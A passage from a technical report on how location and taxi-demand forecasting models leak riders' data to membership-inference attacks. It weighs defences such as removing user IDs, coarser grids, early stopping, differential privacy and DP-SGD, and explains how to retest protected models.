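The law may also change. The EU is negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its rules on data and technology. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, on which the test for anonymous models depends. They must still negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

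## Reducing the leak and testing again

A taxi firm whose model fails a membership test can leave out data the model doesn't need, train on more people, stop training sooner, or add random noise to the counts or the training. The measures without noise usually reduce accuracy only slightly, so a firm would try them first. They weaken known attacks but don't limit what a better attack might find.

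### Leaving out user IDs

If a next-location model takes a user ID as input, anyone who knows the ID can query the model about that user. All the attacks in *Where Have You Been?* do this, so none of them would run as designed on a model without IDs. An attacker would have to identify the user another way, for example by entering the places the user visited that morning.

The routes can still leave traces in the parameters. Kouam and colleagues audited models with and without IDs on the same Shenzhen phone records. A lower preference is a stronger sign of memorisation:

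| Model | Takes a user ID | Next-place accuracy | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one day of history | no | 89.7% | 0.10 |
| LSTM, three days of history | no | 90.0% | 0.07 |
| DeepMove, recent history | no | 92.7% | 0.28 |
| DeepMove, averaged history | yes | 92.4% | 0.22 |

Both LSTMs showed a stronger sign of memorisation than the DeepMove version with IDs. The designs also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the ID, and familiar places may explain part of every figure. But including the ID didn't improve accuracy here, and on the Shanghai data the DeepMove version without it was 13 points more accurate than the version with it. IDs probably matter more for check-ins, where two people who have made the same stops often go on to different places.

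Demand models don't use rider IDs, but a firm can still leave out vehicle numbers and the number of trips between each pair of squares, both of which make individuals easier to find.

### Larger squares and longer slots

Larger squares protect a rider by putting other people in the same count. The commuter from the quiet suburb is the only rider counted in her 1 km square at seven. If the firm merges four squares into one that includes two neighbours who usually leave in the same hour, her trip raises the count from two to three, and the label is "low" with or without her.

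Larger squares make the forecast less precise. A driver sent to a 1 km square is at most 1.4 km from the passenger in a straight line, but in a 2 km square the distance can be 2.8 km. On a morning when both neighbours stay at home, the label still depends on the commuter.

Some publishers hide small counts instead. In *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2023) cite the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which hides counts below 15 in its cancer statistics, and point out that this offers no provable protection. An attacker who knows 14 of the passengers in a square can tell from a published count of 15 that someone else was there.

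### More people and fewer passes over the data

The attacks by Johansson and colleagues weakened as the training group grew, but adding riders would help a taxi firm only if they travel where and when the exposed riders do. Ten thousand new customers downtown would not protect the commuter who travels in a different map square at seven.

An attack can also expose more people even as its success rate falls. If it succeeds on 10% of 1,000 riders, it exposes 100 people. If the firm doubles its data to 2,000 riders and the rate falls to 6%, the attack exposes 120.

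Stopping training early usually doesn't reduce accuracy on new data, because training a model for too long makes its predictions on that data worse. Cai and colleagues tested early stopping as a defence, training for five passes over the data instead of their usual 200. They separately tested weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Both protected users' favourite places less well than defences that add noise.

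Early stopping didn't prevent the leaks that Johansson and colleagues found, or the signs of memorisation in the models that Kouam and colleagues audited. Kouam and colleagues probably decided when to stop by testing on later days from the same people. A model that has memorised those people's routines predicts those days well, so a firm should instead test on riders whose data it left out of training.

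### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy can apply to any random procedure, including the training of a model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one unit, and let $O$ be any set of possible results. A procedure $A$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\delta$$

for every such pair and every $O$. Suppose $D$ includes the commuter and $D'$ doesn't. Take any membership test, and let $O$ be all the models for which it would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the test's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

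$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\epsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

The limit holds for every test, including those that use the parameters and those that nobody has invented yet. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and $\delta$ close to zero, it works out as follows:

| Epsilon | Highest possible TPR | Chance that a flagged person is a member, if 1% of candidates are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
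| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 60% |
| 10 | no useful limit | 91% |

At an epsilon of 1, even the best test is nearly useless. At 5, it could identify one member in seven. Above about 6.9, $e^\epsilon$ exceeds 1,000, so the formula allows a true positive rate of 100%.

$\delta$ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record in full with a probability of 0.1% would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a $\delta$ of 0.001. Cai and colleagues used that $\delta$ with about 14,000 training days, so their guarantee would formally allow about 14 of those days to be published in full. A firm should set $\delta$ well below one divided by the number of people in its data.

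### Protection per trip and per person

If the unit of privacy is a trip, a person's total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for all their trips, a property called group privacy. Someone who takes 100 trips, each protected at an epsilon of 0.1, has a total of 10, which the table shows gives no useful bound. At the same epsilon per trip, the commuter's 130 trips total 13, and a driver's 1,300 pick-ups total 130.

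Privacy loss also adds up over repeated releases. Kohli and colleagues built daily tables of trips between regions from the call records of 7 million Afghan phone users over 305 days. The average user made 14 trips between provinces and 52 between districts. At an epsilon of 0.5 per trip, that user's total epsilon is 7 for the province trips and 26 for the district trips. For someone at the 95th percentile, with 251 trips between districts, the total is about 125.

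The 7 enters the definition as $e^7$, a factor of about 1,100, so the guarantee for an average user is far weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes the 7 itself as the factor, so that an attacker's information about a person is at most seven times higher than without that person's data.

To protect people, a publisher caps the number of trips each person contributes and scales the noise to the cap. If someone made more than $T$ trips, Kohli and colleagues keep a random $T$ of them. Their cap applies to each day's table separately, so a person's total epsilon still grows with every day of data.

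For a taxi firm with few riders, this protection makes the data much less accurate. Hiding all 130 of the commuter's pick-ups at an epsilon of 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of 184, in a table whose largest counts are about 20. Capping each rider at ten trips still leaves a standard deviation of 14, and it discards most of the regular customers' trips.

### Noise on the counts

Kohli and colleagues' method has three steps:

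1. Count the trips from each region to each other region.
2. Add random noise to every count from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with scale $T/\epsilon$. For protection per trip, $T$ is 1.
3. Round the results, and replace anything below a chosen threshold (15 in their experiments) with zero.

Anything computed from a table of noisy counts has the same privacy guarantee as the table. A demand model trained only on these counts therefore has the same epsilon, however long it trains and whoever gets its parameters. The guarantee no longer holds if the firm uses the raw counts again, for example to scale the inputs or decide when to stop training. The firm should also reuse one noisy table, since adding fresh noise to the same counts for each new model increases the total epsilon.

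If firms train jointly and each adds noise to its own table, the noise adds up in the combined count. With 16 firms, it is four times as large as if a trusted party had added noise once.

Protecting each trip separately does not hide the commuter's repeated morning trips. If a model's only inputs are the square and the hour, and no noise is added, her trips decide the labels of all 65 weekday records at seven. With noise at an epsilon of 1, an hour with no pick-ups shows at least one 30% of the time, and an hour with one real pick-up does so 70% of the time. About 45 of the 65 records then show demand if her trips are in the data, compared with about 20 if they are not, so a model trained on these labels will still reveal whether her trips were included.

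At an epsilon of 0.1, the numbers are about 34 and 31, which are hard to tell apart. But 48% of the city's empty records now show passengers who don't exist. A forecaster can average out some of this noise. Over 65 days, the noise that remains in a square's average count at a given hour has a standard deviation of 1.8, which is tolerable downtown but far too large in the suburbs.

A firm could also add noise earlier, to each GPS position. In *Location Privacy Protection through Road Network Adaptability and User Mobility Prediction*, Santos, Cunha and Vilela keep the altered position on a road and add more noise where a person's next position is easy to predict. Each reported position weakens the privacy guarantee, so one of their two methods predicts the next five positions and, if they are close together, reports a single altered point for all of them.

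### What the noise costs a decision-maker

Kohli and colleagues tested whether officials would make the same decisions with noisy tables. In one experiment they simulated an epidemic that spreads as people move around Afghanistan. Officials impose local measures wherever the model estimates that more than 20% of people are infected. The team compared each day's decisions with those based on the raw counts. These are the results at an epsilon of 0.5 per trip:

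| Start of outbreak | Regions | Decisions that matched | Measures triggered by raw data that the noisy data also triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul | 34 provinces | 99% | 98% |
| Kabul | 421 districts | 91% | 80% |
| Hirat | 34 provinces | 96% | 85% |
| Hirat | 421 districts | 72% | 35% |

The loss is small for large regions with many travellers. For districts in the Hirat outbreak, officials would have missed two thirds of the measures despite a 72% match.

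Much of the damage probably comes from the threshold, not the noise. On a typical day, 98% of the district pairs had fewer than 15 trips, so step 3 deleted nearly all of them. In a second experiment, on people fleeing the 2015 battle of Kunduz, the error in the estimated number leaving was 2.6% at an epsilon of 1 but 2.0% at an epsilon of 0.1, because the larger noise lifted more of the small counts over the threshold. A taxi firm whose counts rarely reach 15 should leave out the threshold, which adds nothing to the formal privacy guarantee.

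### A membership test that noise hardly changed

The team also attacked its own tables. It picked 100 phone users who had travelled between provinces in both halves of the 305 days. For each user, the team trained a classifier on the first half to recognise the days when that person appeared in the table, then tested the classifier on the second half.

On raw tables, the better of two classifiers had an AUC of 0.643. On noisy tables, its AUC was 0.626 to 0.628 if the attacker had trained on raw tables and 0.634 to 0.636 if the attacker had trained on noisy ones. An epsilon of 0.1 protected people no better than an epsilon of 1. The paper's estimate that this small drop means roughly 100,000 fewer identifiable people is invalid because an AUC isn't a share of people.

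Differential privacy limits the AUC to $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$. With an epsilon of 0.1, the limit is 0.525 for someone who made one trip that day. The limit would reach 0.63 only for someone who made more than five trips between provinces in a day, which few people do, so an AUC of 0.63 doesn't show that the noise failed.

The classifier must therefore have learned something besides the person's own trips. People tend to travel on the same days, such as holidays, so a table that shows heavy traffic makes it more likely that any given person travelled. Noise meant to hide single trips can't hide this shared pattern. The experiment has the same flaw as a test that takes members from March and non-members from April, so it provides little evidence about whether the method protects anyone.

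### Noise during training

If the firm needs to train on raw records, it can add the noise to the training itself. The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent:

1. The software picks a random batch of $B$ training examples.
2. For each example, it computes the gradient $g_i$, a list of numbers that determines how to change each parameter to reduce the loss on that example.
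3. It shortens any gradient that is longer than a limit $C$. With a limit of 5, the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). This is called clipping.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each number in the sum.
5. It divides by $B$ and updates the parameters.
6. After training, an accounting method combines the privacy loss of all the steps into one epsilon.

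Steps 3 to 5 replace the usual average gradient with

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Clipping limits how far one example can push the model, and the noise hides a push of that size.

Johansson and colleagues trained their more accurate forecaster, N-HiTS, this way on the electricity data, with batches of 1,024 windows and a clipping limit of 10. They then reran two attacks on single windows. The last column is the forecasting error (SMAPE):

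| Training | TPR at 0.1% FPR, DTS | TPR at 0.1% FPR, Multi-Signal LiRA | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 3.32% | 0.166 |
| Clipping only | 5.69% | 3.02% | 0.178 |
| Clipping, noise 0.2 | 5.71% | 2.85% | 0.176 |
| Clipping, noise 0.8 | 4.91% | 1.91% | 0.181 |
| Clipping, noise 1.0 | 3.26% | 1.88% | 0.196 |

The strongest setting cut the better attack's success by more than half and raised the forecasting error by 17%. Clipping alone accounts for over a third of each change, although it gives no privacy guarantee. The same attack's results varied by about 3.5 points between runs in the main experiments, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But both attacks weakened, so the whole drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

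The paper doesn't report epsilon. If training drew its batches at random and ran for the full 50 passes, standard accounting gives an epsilon between 2 and 3 per window for the noisiest setting, which would cap the true positive rate at about 2%. The attack's true positive rate was 3.26%. The two figures are compatible because the guarantee covers one window, while the experiment either included all of a customer's 14,881 windows in the training data or left them all out, so the attack could pick up their combined effect.

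### Why place recommendation lost so much more

Cai and colleagues applied DP-SGD to a model that recommends places on Foursquare. At an epsilon of 5, the model's top ten included the right place in 4.97% of cases, down from 71%.

The mobility model chooses among more than 4,000 places by learning each person's habits, which differential privacy is designed to hide. By contrast, electricity use follows a daily curve that many customers share, so a forecaster can learn it even if no single customer's data has much influence.

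The experiments also differ in how much noise reaches each parameter in one step, which is $\sigma C/B$. In the electricity experiment that is 1 × 10 / 1,024, or about 0.01. The formula in *Where Have You Been?* gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.76 for an epsilon of 5. If the team kept its usual batches of 32 and used a clipping limit of 10, the noise is about 0.24, roughly 24 times as much as in the electricity experiment. The formula applies to a single noisy release, so if the team used it directly for each training step, the epsilon of the whole run is higher than 5.

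Users also got little protection in return for the lost accuracy. The privacy guarantee covers one training example, which here is a day of someone's check-ins. The average user had about 13 such days in the training data, so their total epsilon is about 66.

Like the electricity task, demand forecasting has few outputs and a shared daily pattern, but taxi datasets are much smaller. CC-Net, the forecaster for five Japanese firms, has 760,000 parameters and trains on batches of 128 records. With a $\sigma$ of 1, the noise vector would be about $872C$ long, while 128 gradients clipped to norm $C$ add up to at most $128C$. A firm that wants to use DP-SGD should start with a much smaller model.

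Another problem with DP-SGD on a demand model is that it protects single cell-hour records. The commuter's pick-ups affect at least 130 of these, so her epsilon is at least 130 times the stated one. Adding noise to the counts, scaled to each rider's trips, suits demand models better. For next-location models, a developer can instead combine all of a person's gradients into one before clipping. This protects all of that person's data, but the noise is averaged over far fewer units.

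In federated learning, the server can protect each firm by clipping its update and adding noise. With only five firms, noise that hides one firm's contribution also hides most of what the others contributed. This may be why Ozeki and colleagues found that such a scheme forecast worse than a model one firm trained alone. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, a 2025 paper, examines the same trade-off for models that generate artificial trajectories.

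### Protecting only the sensitive parts

Cai and colleagues argue that most check-ins don't need protection, and that a user may care only about hiding a few, such as those at home. Selective differential privacy adds noise only for the data that someone has marked as sensitive. They used a version with two phases:

1. The developer removes the sensitive items from the training data and trains the model normally.
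2. The developer continues training on the full data with DP-SGD.

The model learns most of what it needs in the first phase, so the noise in the second does less damage. The results depended on the attack:

- **Finding a user's favourite place:** the attack's success fell from 30% to 1%, for a drop of about 10% in accuracy. Replacing sensitive places with others within 400 metres did about as well, and the model could still recommend somewhere close by.
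- **Testing for a whole day:** protecting a random 30% of the trajectories cost little accuracy, but protecting all of them cost a lot.
- **Testing for a visit to one place:** protecting nearly all visits kept the attack below a true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 10%, but ruined the recommendations. Protecting just 30% of them still cost 20% in accuracy.

No defence stopped all the attacks with only minor drawbacks. The attack that tests for a single visit, which a stranger would most likely run, was the hardest to stop.

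Someone also has to decide which data is sensitive. In the experiments, the protected 30% was chosen at random, whereas real users would pick their homes and clinics. The model trains on the rest of the data without noise, and that data may reveal what was protected. If the firm removes the commuter's Thursday visits to the clinic but keeps her taxi rides to the street outside, the model still learns in the first phase where she goes on Thursdays.

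### Testing the protected model

After making these changes, the firm should rerun its strongest attack. It should train every reference model with the same clipping, noise and other protections as the target. If it reuses its old reference models, it will be testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

The test should also cover the unit the firm wants to protect. After protecting the forecaster with DP-SGD, Johansson and colleagues reran their attacks only on single windows. Their attacks on whole customers had been far more successful, so the 3.26% that remained could still be enough to identify most customers.

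The firm can check the attack's results against the guarantee. Suppose it claims an epsilon of 1 per rider, and its attack flags 3 of 3,000 non-members and 60 of 3,000 members. The true positive rate is 2%, far above the 0.27% that an epsilon of 1 allows at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Either the code has a bug, or raw data got in somewhere, or the epsilon covers a trip instead of a rider. The measured rates correspond to an epsilon of at least $\ln(2/0.1)$, or about 3, though that figure is rough because there were only three false alarms.

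A result below the limit doesn't confirm the claim. If the attack on a model with an epsilon of 5 does no better than guessing at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a better attack could still catch up to 14.8% of members without violating the guarantee. If the firm used only larger squares and early stopping, there is no guaranteed limit on how many members an attack could catch.

If a firm tests ten protected versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest attack success, part of that low score is luck. It should test the chosen version again, with new reference models and riders who were not in the earlier tests.

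The firm also needs to repeat the test whenever it retrains, because each new model trained on the same riders' raw trips adds to their total epsilon. If it runs a query interface, it can withdraw a model when someone publishes a stronger attack, but it can't take back a file that a city or a competitor has already downloaded.
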